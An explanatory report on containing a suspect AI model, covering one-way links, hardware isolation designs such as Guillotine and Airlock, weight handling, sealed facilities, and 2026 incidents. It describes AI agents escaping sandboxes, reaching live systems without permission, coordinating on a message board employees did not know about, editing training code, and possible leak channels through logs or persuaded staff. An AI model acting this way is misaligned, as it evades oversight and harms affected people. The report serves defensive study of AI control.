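A one-way link, or data diode, uses hardware to restrict traffic to one direction. A firewall can set the same restriction in software, but a configuration error can remove it. In a common design, a single optical fiber joins a light source on the sending side to a detector on the receiving side. The receiver has no light source, so it cannot send anything back, even to confirm that a message arrived. The sender so has to repeat important data or add codes that let the receiver repair errors. Programs that normally wait for a reply need a relay on each side.

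A one-way link into the facility lets the laboratory deliver updates without giving the model a way to reply. A one-way link out lets the laboratory collect logs, but it also carries anything else the model can write into them. Slowing the outward link helps protect the weights. Sending one terabyte would take about 93 days at one megabit a second, compared with 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second. But the slow link can still carry about 20,000 words of plain text every second, more than enough for a stolen password or a message meant to influence whoever reads the logs. If the laboratory installs links in both directions, together they form a two-way channel, so someone independent of the model must check what passes through each.

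The engineers also need a way to control the machines after blocking the main network. Many servers contain a small management computer that can restart the server, switch it off or show its screen even when the main operating system has stopped responding. A separate network connects these management computers through its own cables and switches. If they shared the main network, blocking it might disconnect the engineers, and a compromised program there might interfere with their controls. The engineers' consoles should also have no connection to the office network, because such a connection would give the cluster another route to the outside.

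### Moving the boundary into hardware

Most sandboxes depend on software, and large programs contain mistakes. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing or virtual-machine product they looked at had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years. They expected an advanced AI to need a cluster whose machines can reach one another but not the internet, with a trusted enforcement program on each machine. They considered graphics processors, from which AI accelerators developed, a particular problem because the software that drives them is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware.

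Unplugging a cable is the simplest hardware isolation, but processors can also enforce boundaries between programs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that puts an AI agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The processor and its firmware, the low-level software built into it, isolate the two from each other and from the host computer. Every file or network request from the agent goes through the supervisor, which checks it against the rules, supplies any credentials and records it. The rules should still apply even if the agent takes over the operating system in its own virtual machine. The design can also anchor log entries in an outside ledger that accepts only additions, so investigators can detect later tampering.

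The prototype runs on a small development board. File-system performance and the delay for short messages worsened by less than 15%, while the amount of data a connection could carry fell by 51% to 70%. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks, but it might matter much more in a cluster that constantly moves data between accelerators. Airlock's protection depends on the hardware, firmware and supervisor being sound, and it does not cover physical attacks. It also cannot detect when an agent takes a permitted action for a bad reason. The agent's virtual machine holds its tools and the program that sends requests to the model. The model may run elsewhere, so the laboratory would have to protect the weights separately.

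*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the control inside the accelerators, with thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip so that bypassing a few would not defeat the switch. The scheme requires about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which could worry the operator of an air-gapped site. That is far too little to hold a model's weights but enough for a short message. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the old ones takes longer, so the scheme could not help a laboratory that had to act today.

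### Guillotine, a design for the whole system

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a hypervisor, a program that runs and controls virtual machines, backed by chip-level separation, physical switches and legal rules. They designed it to contain a finished, deployed model that might escape by accident or on purpose, perhaps after studying the system that confines it. They also aim to stop a model from setting off a runaway increase in its intelligence by repeatedly improving itself. They trust the design's chips, control software and physical safeguards, but only partly trust its human administrators, since a model might manipulate them.

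At the chip level, Guillotine separates the processor cores that run the model's code from those that run the hypervisor. The hypervisor has its own memory, which is not wired to the model cores. The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, or switch it off. They can also lock the model's memory so that the model cannot change existing program code or add new code. Mickens and colleagues include this lock specifically to prevent self-improvement.

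The software level handles everything that enters or leaves. A model core cannot directly operate a network card, a disk or even a graphics processor. It writes a request to shared memory, and a hypervisor core inspects the request before carrying it out. Guillotine calls these channels "ports". Because all traffic uses them, the hypervisor can record it for a misbehavior detector, which may raise an alarm and trigger tighter isolation. A Guillotine system also refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, so that confined models cannot work together to improve themselves.

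The physical level consists of a control console, the detector, and kill switches for cables and power. Together with the software controls, these provide six levels of isolation. The last column below is based on ordinary working memory's need for power.

| Level | What happens | What investigators can still examine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its permitted ports | Live memory and logs |
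| Probation | The hypervisor limits inputs or outputs, or records more | Live memory and fuller logs |
| Severed | The model loses every port but its cores stay on | Live memory and logs |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables reversibly | Disks and saved logs |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches damage the cables, so staff must replace them | Disks and saved logs |
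| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the equipment | Only records kept elsewhere |

Once the laboratory has blocked traffic, the severed level comes closest to what it needs, because engineers can examine the model while the model cannot communicate. But Guillotine switches straight to the offline level if the console and the hypervisor cores stop receiving regular signals from each other, or if the hypervisor detects certain faults in itself. Going offline is safer if the controls have failed, but it erases working memory, so the laboratory would want the hypervisor to save important records continuously.

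Seven administrators oversee the console. Any three can tighten the model's isolation, but relaxing it takes five. The model would need to win over five administrators either to loosen its restrictions or to prevent tighter ones, because with only four on its side, the remaining three could still tighten them.

The fourth part, which Mickens and colleagues call the policy hypervisor, is a set of laws. Regulators would require dangerous models to run on Guillotine systems and would inspect the hardware in person, including the kill switches. Companies that complied could receive some protection from liability.

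Guillotine is only a design, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or speed measurements. Some of the parts exist separately, including Apple's protections against changes to core system code, small hypervisors with mathematical proofs of correctness, and security devices that require several people to approve an action. Someone would still have to build the special processor that joins them, and sending every request for a graphics processor through another core might be slow. The design also doesn't specify how the misbehavior detector would recognize a dangerous model, which may be the hardest part.

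Guillotine assumes that training has finished, so it fits the running case imperfectly. The research model's job includes writing and testing new code, and locking its program memory would prevent much of that work. The lock also covers only machine code, but developers write much of their training code in Python, which another program reads and carries out. The laboratory would also have to keep that program and the training tools away from the model.

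### Stopping self-modification inside the boundary

Even with every outside link closed, the research model could go on training successors, because it would still have permission to edit the training code and access to 40,000 accelerators. Mickens and colleagues say that runaway self-improvement requires an AI to have access to code and weights, either its own or another model's. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists isolating the servers that run a model separately from freezing the systems that train it further.

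To stop the self-improvement, engineers would make the approved weights and training code read-only, remove the model's permission to start training jobs, and block it from replacing the version in use. Only an account the model cannot use should be able to change these settings. A program on another machine could then compare fingerprints of the files every few minutes and freeze the instances if one changed. Babcock and colleagues call this type of alarm a technical tripwire, because it detects self-modification without interpreting the AI's thoughts or plans.

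Reducing computing power would only slow self-improvement. Suppose the laboratory keeps 50 instances for study, on 400 of its 40,000 accelerators. A training run that took one day on all 40,000 would then take about 100 days, if the work divided evenly and the smaller group had enough memory. But a modest adjustment to the existing weights could need far less computing, and might still finish in an afternoon.

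Making the weights read-only does not prevent changes to the software around the model. An instance that can save notes, write tools or change its standing instructions may become better at its work without changing its weights. Engineers could start every session from the same approved copy of that software, and save a copy of the old session for investigators before erasing it. The model would then lose useful notes along with harmful ones, and researchers would have to approve any tool they wanted it to keep.

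## What does moving the AI to a sealed facility add, and what does it cost?

A network cut-off leaves the research model on machines it has already used. In the running case, engineers know that it altered its training code on those machines, and they cannot easily rule out other changes there. A sealed facility would give them hardware the model has never used and control over every person and drive that enters or leaves. It would also limit the damage if a software boundary failed, because a model that escaped its virtual machine would still have no outside network to use. Engadget reports that OpenAI's test agents escaped the virtual machines that confined them.

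The laboratory needs a sealed facility only if it wants to keep running the model. Otherwise it can stop every instance and lock an encrypted copy of the weights in a safe, which costs very little.

### Moving a file under guard

Moving a model means copying its weights, so engineers also have to destroy or lock every copy they leave behind. They should stop the instances first so nothing alters the weights or makes more copies during the move. In the running case, they might move only the research model and leave the successor in encrypted storage.

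Two engineers compute the file's fingerprint on a machine the model has never used, and both sign the result. They write an encrypted copy to a new drive, put the drive in a numbered, tamper-evident bag and stay with it until they hand it over. At each handover, both sides check the bag's number and sign a log. Other staff carry the decryption key by a different route, so someone who stole only the drive couldn't read the file.

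At the facility, staff check the seal, decrypt the file and compute the fingerprint again. A match proves that the file did not change on the way, but not that it was sound to begin with. If the model had altered its weights a week earlier, the copy would contain the same alteration. The engineers therefore also need a fingerprint from the end of training, stored where the model could not reach it. Some file formats can carry programs with the weights, so the engineers should use one that holds only numbers. They should also rebuild the surrounding software from approved sources, because copying it from the old cluster could bring the unapproved changes with it.

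### Proving that the other copies are gone

NIST's guidelines for erasing storage media describe three degrees of erasure. Clearing overwrites the data through the drive's ordinary commands, which can miss spare areas on modern solid-state drives. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory. Destroying does the same and also leaves the drive unusable. After each erasure, staff fill in a certificate with the drive's serial number, the method, the result of the check and the name of whoever erased the drive.

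Erasing every copy of the weights is hard because there are so many drives. If each server holds eight accelerators, the laboratory's 40,000 accelerators sit in 5,000 servers, and each server probably keeps a copy of the weights on its own disk so that it can restart quickly. If erasure worked on 99.9% of those disks, about five copies would survive. Even if each disk had a 99.99% chance of being erased, there would be a 39% chance that at least one copy survived, assuming that the failures were independent.

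Encryption makes deletion much more reliable if the laboratory set it up before the incident. When every stored copy is encrypted with the same key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable at once. But this fails if someone kept a copy of the key or an instance of the AI had already written the weights somewhere without encryption. Even with certificates of erasure for 5,000 disks, the laboratory cannot prove that no other copy exists, because a certificate can only cover a drive that someone knows about.

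The laboratory may prefer to keep one encrypted copy as evidence. It can split the key among five people so that any three can reconstruct the key together. No one person could then decrypt the copy alone, and it would still be readable if one person lost their share.

### What two servers can and cannot do

The sealed site can be small. The laboratory could buy two servers, each with eight accelerators that have 141 gigabytes of memory, an older and smaller type than its main data centers use. One server would have 1,128 gigabytes, barely enough to hold the one-terabyte file of weights. Two would have 2,256 gigabytes, enough for the weights and the material that one instance is working on. The laboratory would then be running one instance instead of 5,000.

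That hardware is much too slow to repeat the model's original training. Suppose each accelerator has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. The sixteen accelerators in the two servers would then perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. If the original run took 5 × 10^26 operations, they would need 7.8 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,500 years, to repeat it. The laboratory's 40,000 accelerators would need about a year at the same speed per chip. Even with a thousandfold improvement in training methods, the sealed site would need two and a half years.

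Memory is another obstacle. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights and the values used to update them. For this model, that comes to 16 terabytes, seven times what the servers have. The system could keep some of that on disk, but training would then be slower still.

The facility's hardware could easily handle smaller training jobs. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so adjusting the trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens (about 7.5 million words) would take at most 6 × 10^19 operations. The job would fit in memory if it added a small set of new weights and left the original trillion unchanged.

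| Job | Operations | Time on the two servers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original training run | 5 × 10^26 | About 2,500 years |
| Train a new model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 | About 22 days |
| Train a new model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | About 5 hours |
| Adjust the existing model on 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 at most | Under 3 hours |
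| Rewrite the software around the model | Very few | Depends on the task |

The second and third jobs need training text as well as computing power, so the laboratory should keep large collections of text out of the facility. The model could write its own training text, but slowly. The servers could produce at most 3,200 tokens a second, assuming two operations per parameter for each token, so 200 billion tokens would take about two years.

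The last two jobs are harder to prevent by limiting hardware. A small sealed site rules out a trillion-parameter successor, but the engineers would still have to lock the weights and reset the software after each session to prevent smaller improvements.

### What the building needs

Governments have the most developed standards for rooms that must not leak information. In the United States, *Intelligence Community Directive 705* governs rooms for the most sensitive intelligence. Its rules cover solid floor-to-ceiling walls, alarms, entry control, soundproofing, and restrictions on phones and other personal electronics. A government official must accredit each room, and a private company needs a government sponsor to get one accredited. A laboratory could copy the design without accreditation, but it would have to find its own inspectors.

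Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. Governments call the study and control of these signals TEMPEST. The usual defense is a continuous metal enclosure with filters on the power lines. A widely used American specification requires 100 decibels of shielding across much of the radio range, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Signals can leak through any door, pipe or air vent. Two servers draw roughly 20 kilowatts and fit inside one shielded room, but a hall with 40,000 accelerators needs far more power and cooling, and therefore more openings in the shield.

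MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the literature on unintended signals like these and assesses whether an existing data center could be made secure enough. MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, has in mind international agreements under which inspectors would record traffic to and from the AI chips. The records would be useful only if they captured all or nearly all of that traffic. A laboratory isolating its own model has an easier task in one respect, because it owns the building and can choose new equipment, whereas the inspectors would have to work in a data center run by someone they did not trust.

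RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the best-known security scheme specifically for AI. Its five levels range from Level 1, which should stop amateurs, to Level 5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Level 5 calls for a completely isolated network for the weights, rigorous device inspections, and hardware that disables most communication. RAND judged that protection against the strongest attackers would need much more investment over the following years. No developer appears to have claimed publicly that it has reached Level 5.

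Later work considers the security of the whole data center rather than just the model weights. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides security into six layers, including physical access, hardware, networks and software. A guarded building would therefore be a poor defense if its chips arrived with a hidden fault. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) looks for gaps in existing standards and argues that AI data centers are a distinct kind of infrastructure because they concentrate enough value to attract both hostile states and sophisticated insiders. RAND's 2026 design for secure inference sites also covers the whole facility.

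All of this work was mainly meant to keep thieves out. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that RAND's levels do not measure whether a sandbox holds when the program inside is trying to get out. It describes a newer scale that grades the strength of a sandbox's barriers from 0 to 4. A barrier scores 1 if the program can ignore it, and 2 if the program cannot bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it. Coder has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction is sound. A laboratory would need to grade its facility both ways, because a site that stopped every foreign spy could still let the model write anything into the outgoing logs.

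### Biosafety laboratories and reactor buildings

In Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that developers should treat AI test sites like the laboratories that contain dangerous viruses and bacteria. He also says that testing models with weaker guardrails is important because it shows in advance what future systems will be able to do. A sealed test site might let engineers study a model without the restrictions that normally hide its full abilities, much as a high-containment laboratory lets scientists work with a live virus.

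The strictest biological laboratories, at biosafety level 4, use several barriers. Staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle samples inside sealed cabinets. The air pressure is lower inside than outside, so air leaks inward, and filters clean the air that the building releases. Workers shower before they leave, and the laboratory sterilizes its waste. An AI facility could borrow the graded safety levels, the accident drills and the rule that nothing leaves without treatment. Its planners should be cautious about how well such rules work, because the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

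The comparison with a virology laboratory fails because the AI's output may itself be dangerous. Virologists can email their results to anyone, because a description of an experiment cannot infect the reader. An AI facility also exists to produce information, but a report from the model might contain code with a hidden flaw or advice that serves the model's own purposes. No filter can remove all of that while leaving the useful part. Unlike a virus, the model could also study the procedures of the people who handle it.

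Nuclear engineers can calculate how bad an accident might get, but nobody can yet calculate the worst thing a model might attempt. Engineers build a reactor's containment to withstand the pressure of a severe accident, then test how much it leaks. Many American reactors are allowed to leak about 0.1% of the air inside per day at that pressure. Regulators can accept this because a small amount of radioactive material generally does less harm than a large one. With information, a small leak can do more harm than a large one. Half of a model's weights might be useless to a thief, while a 20-character password could give away an entire network.

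Nuclear inspectors can also weigh and count their material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, and inspectors look for losses on that scale. Removing plutonium leaves less in the store, but copying an AI's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so finding the weights still in the safe does not rule out a copy elsewhere.

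An AI laboratory has one advantage over a reactor's operators, which is that a model does nothing once its last instance stops, while a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling for a long time. The laboratory can store a stopped model without constant attention, as long as it protects the file from theft.

### The cost of working behind the wall

Steven Adler objected to air-gapping data centers because researchers would have to work on site and a company acting alone might gain too little safety in return, according to InfoCom's report of his October 2026 comments to Fortune. OpenAI's researchers still control experiments remotely, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. This lets them stay in their offices but leaves a working connection between those offices and the data center.

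Adler's first point is a strong argument against sealing every training cluster, since thousands of researchers use them, but it is weaker for a site with two servers and one suspect model, which needs far fewer people. His point about acting alone is also weaker here. If rivals kept training similar models online, one company's precautions would do little about the risk from the industry as a whole, but they would still contain the model that had rewritten its own training code. Adler was discussing data centers and Lohn was discussing test sites, so a laboratory could agree with both. The choice would be harder if the suspicious behavior appeared only during large training runs, which the laboratory could not study on two servers.

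Even a small site needs many staff. Keeping one person on duty at all hours means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five people after allowing for holidays and sick leave. Keeping two people at the entrance and two with the machines would therefore take about 20. At $250,000 each in pay and overheads, they would cost $5 million a year.

Lost research could cost far more. If an accelerator is worth $2 an hour, the laboratory loses $1.9 million for every day that all 40,000 stand idle. Three such days would cost more than a year of staffing at the sealed site, and waiting 60 days for builders to finish it would cost about $115 million. That is an upper limit, because the laboratory could probably return many of the accelerators to other work after checking them. The possible loss is still a good reason to prepare the room and buy the servers before an emergency.

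OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that delays are likely even without a new building. In August 2026, it said stricter isolation in its existing research clusters had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure but reported that a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first. That order would also make sense in the running case, because the purpose of keeping the model on is to find out what it did.

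Maintenance would be slower but manageable. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 accelerators. At that rate, a cluster of 40,000 would have about 19 interruptions a day, and the sealed site's 16 accelerators would have one about every four months. Staff could not send a faulty drive back to its manufacturer, so the facility would need spare parts and a way to destroy the parts they replace. Security fixes would also arrive late, because someone would have to inspect each one before carrying it in.

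Some research would also be less realistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav, who is chief executive of Irregular and co-wrote RAND's security levels, thinks certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, possibly including the internet. Otherwise a test might not show what the model could do in a real attack. Stored web pages are a partial substitute, though InfoCom notes that it is still uncertain whether they will work as well as open access. This matters less in the running case, because the engineers mainly need to study an edit to training code, which they can do offline.

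### Insiders and the journey

A sealed facility reduces the number of people who could steal the weights but gives each of them more power. If 1,000 employees can reach the weights now, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10%. With 20 people it falls to 0.2%, and even if staff at the sealed site were ten times as likely to leak, it would be only 2%. These rates are invented, but the smaller group would still lower the risk if the real rates were considerably different.

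With fewer colleagues around, however, misconduct may go unnoticed for longer. The laboratory can require two people for every sensitive action, rotate the pairs and have someone outside the team review the logs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* describes similar controls already in use at OpenAI, including fingerprint scans, offline servers and designated areas where only approved staff could discuss sensitive projects. OpenAI introduced those measures to prevent leaks to competitors, but a person who would never sell a secret might still be persuaded to help a model.

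Lisa Thiergart argues in her talk *Security* that developers should treat the AI as a new type of insider threat. The laboratory would then trust the model no more than it trusts a new technician, and would not let it approve software updates, manage passwords or choose which logs the reviewers see. Many laboratories now use AI for this kind of work, so the sealed site might need people to do jobs that the rest of the company has automated.

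The move also creates risks. The laboratory has to keep the original until staff have verified the new copy, so at least three copies exist for a while, including the one on the drive. A rushed team may skip the fingerprint check or forget a backup. Encryption makes theft of the drive much less serious, but a mistake in handling the key could expose the weights or make them unreadable. If the original stays encrypted in storage with every instance stopped, the laboratory has little reason to hurry.

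Building the sealed room on the same site as one of the data centers would shorten the journey to a few hundred meters and remove most of the risk of theft on the way. But the room would need its own power controls, guards and management network. Otherwise the model would share equipment with the cluster it had just left. The staff could practice the whole transfer, including erasing the original, with a harmless one-terabyte file, and then ask a separate team to search for copies they had missed.

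## What happened when developers cut off or paused their models in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work on some of their most capable models, and later restricted those models' internet access, because models had accessed outside computer systems without permission. None of these incidents is a documented case of runaway self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that both companies' models seemed to stay focused on their assigned evaluations rather than pursue goals of their own. One Anthropic model broke into a real company's application, but during part of its run it stopped its attack after concluding that it had reached an account unrelated to the exercise.

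The pauses are still the closest evidence of how quickly a laboratory can notice a problem and stop a model, and of what it loses by doing so. They are weaker evidence of whether a laboratory would notice uncontrolled self-improvement, the trigger in the running case. OpenAI built its monitors to detect unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that edited its own training code with a valid credential might not set off any of them.

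### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Business Standard, OpenAI was running them without the usual safeguards because it expected the sandbox to hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference on August 5 that the agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

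OpenAI first stopped only the research runs that could execute code or use internet tools. It then paused more widely because of the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra, which it had not yet released. On August 7, it determined that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability, meaning the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without help. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Astra had no part in the breach.

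On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the behavior that scores well is strengthened. OpenAI used the time to tighten its research environments, attack them to find flaws, and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it collected evidence from smaller ones. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on August 26 that the run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

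The next incident came 23 days later, on September 20. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes a research model whose training task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the model gained limited internet access and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and does not plan to resume training that model.

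The company also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, its second pause in three months by The Insider's count. It published an account of the incident on September 25 and resumed training on October 1, at most 11 days after the pause began.

During that pause, OpenAI had its agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave them code, configuration details, and goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary. The tests still found weaknesses in the isolation, which OpenAI says it has fixed. The company now reserves computing power to run such tests continuously and includes the results in the safety cases used to decide whether frontier training can go ahead.

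METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither organization has verified the company's fixes for the problems they found.

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access. The policy was already at least partly in force in September, when a model got outside the "offline world" that OpenAI had built to replace the live web, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026). The October announcement therefore covered a strengthened version of the network cut-off that the September incident had tested.

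### Inside the offline world

OpenAI's agents still have web browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but these connect to stored material. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* lists an internal search index, copies of web pages and a message board. An agent can search for a page and read it without contacting the original website. It can also use the message board to work with other agents, but only those OpenAI has authorized.

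OpenAI built all this so its models could practice browsing the web and using applications, which the agents it sells do for customers. A stored web lacks any page that nobody saved, and its copies of pages that have since changed are out of date.

Several layers of isolation surround the tools. Restricted containers limit what a program can use on its machine, and lightweight virtual machines separate it further from the host computer. Identity controls determine which accounts can use a service. Traffic filters and network divisions limit where data can travel, and another system is meant to halt a run if it detects dangerous activity. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that the later layers should stop an agent that gets past an earlier one. OpenAI had set a similar requirement in August, that one compromised program or support service should not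 be enough to open a way to the internet.

OpenAI kept the offline world's support connections for measurements, logging and authentication, so it is not air-gapped. Steven Adler's objection about moving research teams to the data centers would apply to removing every outside link.

OpenAI's stated standard allows such links. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company as saying it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". A laboratory could meet that standard and still let a model's records leave the building through an approved channel. The running case might need a stricter standard, because the engineers already suspect the model of making changes it should not have made.

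### Anthropic's halted tests

On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations. The company had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic says Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company running the environment had noticed the mistake.

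The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It said the model did not escape its sandbox and that it found no real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practice tasks. By August 31, the halted evaluations were running again and most, but not all, of the paused environments had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

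ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also reassigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned new rules for outside testers. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

The investigation then found less severe incidents outside cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's October 9 report described models that had submitted real forms, run commands on a university's server and obtained public data that normally costs money. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the affected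 agencies.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. The restriction is narrower than OpenAI's, which covers frontier training as well as most evaluation.

One of the October cases shows why giving a model a stored copy of a website is not enough if it can still reach the real one. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased research model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In OpenAI's offline world, the same mistake should produce only an error message if the isolation works.

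### From the alarm to the stop

OpenAI has published several of its own figures for how quickly it can respond, but only some come from a live incident.

| What OpenAI reports | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after the agents escaped in July | About 30 minutes | Replay of recorded activity through newer monitors |
| Alert after the model reached the internet in September | Within 15 minutes | Live incident |
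| Start of human review | 3 minutes after the alert | Live incident |
| Manual stop in September | About 2.5 hours later | Live incident |
| Time to issue an alert once monitors surface a concern | 30 minutes | Target |
| Time for responders to rule out a false alarm before pausing | 30 minutes | Rule |
| Time to stop a model after the instruction | At most 35 seconds | Stated limit of a system announced in November |
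| Cost of monitoring | About 20% of the inference computing monitored | Estimate |

The replay is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring system can recognize the Hugging Face incident, but weaker evidence that it would catch a different one. Business Today reports that the alert in the replay came more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors after the breach, when it already knew what the agents had done. The recorded agents also could not adapt to the new monitors, and nobody had to decide whether to interrupt a valuable experiment.

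September was a better test. Detection went well, but stopping the run did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responders, which covers only the most serious alerts, should have limited that confusion. If the rule applied here, the run should have ended within about 45 minutes of the model reaching the internet, but it continued for roughly two hours beyond that.

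OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central service that gives every research job permission to use a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job registers with Control Room under an approved safety case.
2. Control Room gives the job an identification number, which the job attaches to every request it sends to a model.
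3. Before the model produces any output, the software running it asks Control Room whether that job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as stopped, and the software refuses the job's next request.

Shutting down a job does not require its own code to obey a command. The 35-second delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions so that Control Room does not have to process every request. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

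In the running case, a ten-gigabit-per-second link could send about 44 gigabytes in 35 seconds, or roughly 4% of the research model's weights. Thirty-five seconds is much better than 2.5 hours, but the count starts only when someone or something gives the order, so a slow decision would still leave enough time to copy all the weights.

Control Room also stops the model's output but leaves the job's ordinary code running, so a file transfer that the code had already begun might continue. The laboratory would still need to block network traffic as well as refuse the model's requests.

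If Control Room fails or is attacked, it blocks every model request until it recovers. When OpenAI announced the system, this rule already applied to research on frontier models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days. This is the safer way to fail, but a fault in one service could halt all of OpenAI's research that uses models. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, because Control Room can refuse a request only if the software first submits it for approval.

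All of these times apply only when a monitor is watching as something goes wrong. Without one, detection can take months. Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks. The police flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident, a delay the police department called "unacceptable".

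Searching old records is also a large job. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the size of the search that found Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents. If each incident had left one revealing transcript, there would have been about one in every 120 million. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would have raised around 480 false alarms alongside the four real ones.

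### What the pauses cost and what came back

Both companies stopped particular kinds of work and brought most of it back within weeks.

| Developer and time | What it stopped | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Some under new controls, with many still waiting in mid-August |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training after two weeks, and the largest planned run on August 28 |
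| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training on October 1, without live internet access |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and internal ones briefly | Running again by August 31 |
| Anthropic, summer | Some higher-risk training environments | Most of them by August 31 |
| Anthropic, October | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Only when safeguards and monitoring prove reliable |

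OpenAI had also interrupted a smaller project, the limited internal use of a model designed to work on a task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in ways earlier tests had not revealed, so the company paused access. It then built new tests from those failures, improved its monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The pause was useful because OpenAI had specific changes to make during it.

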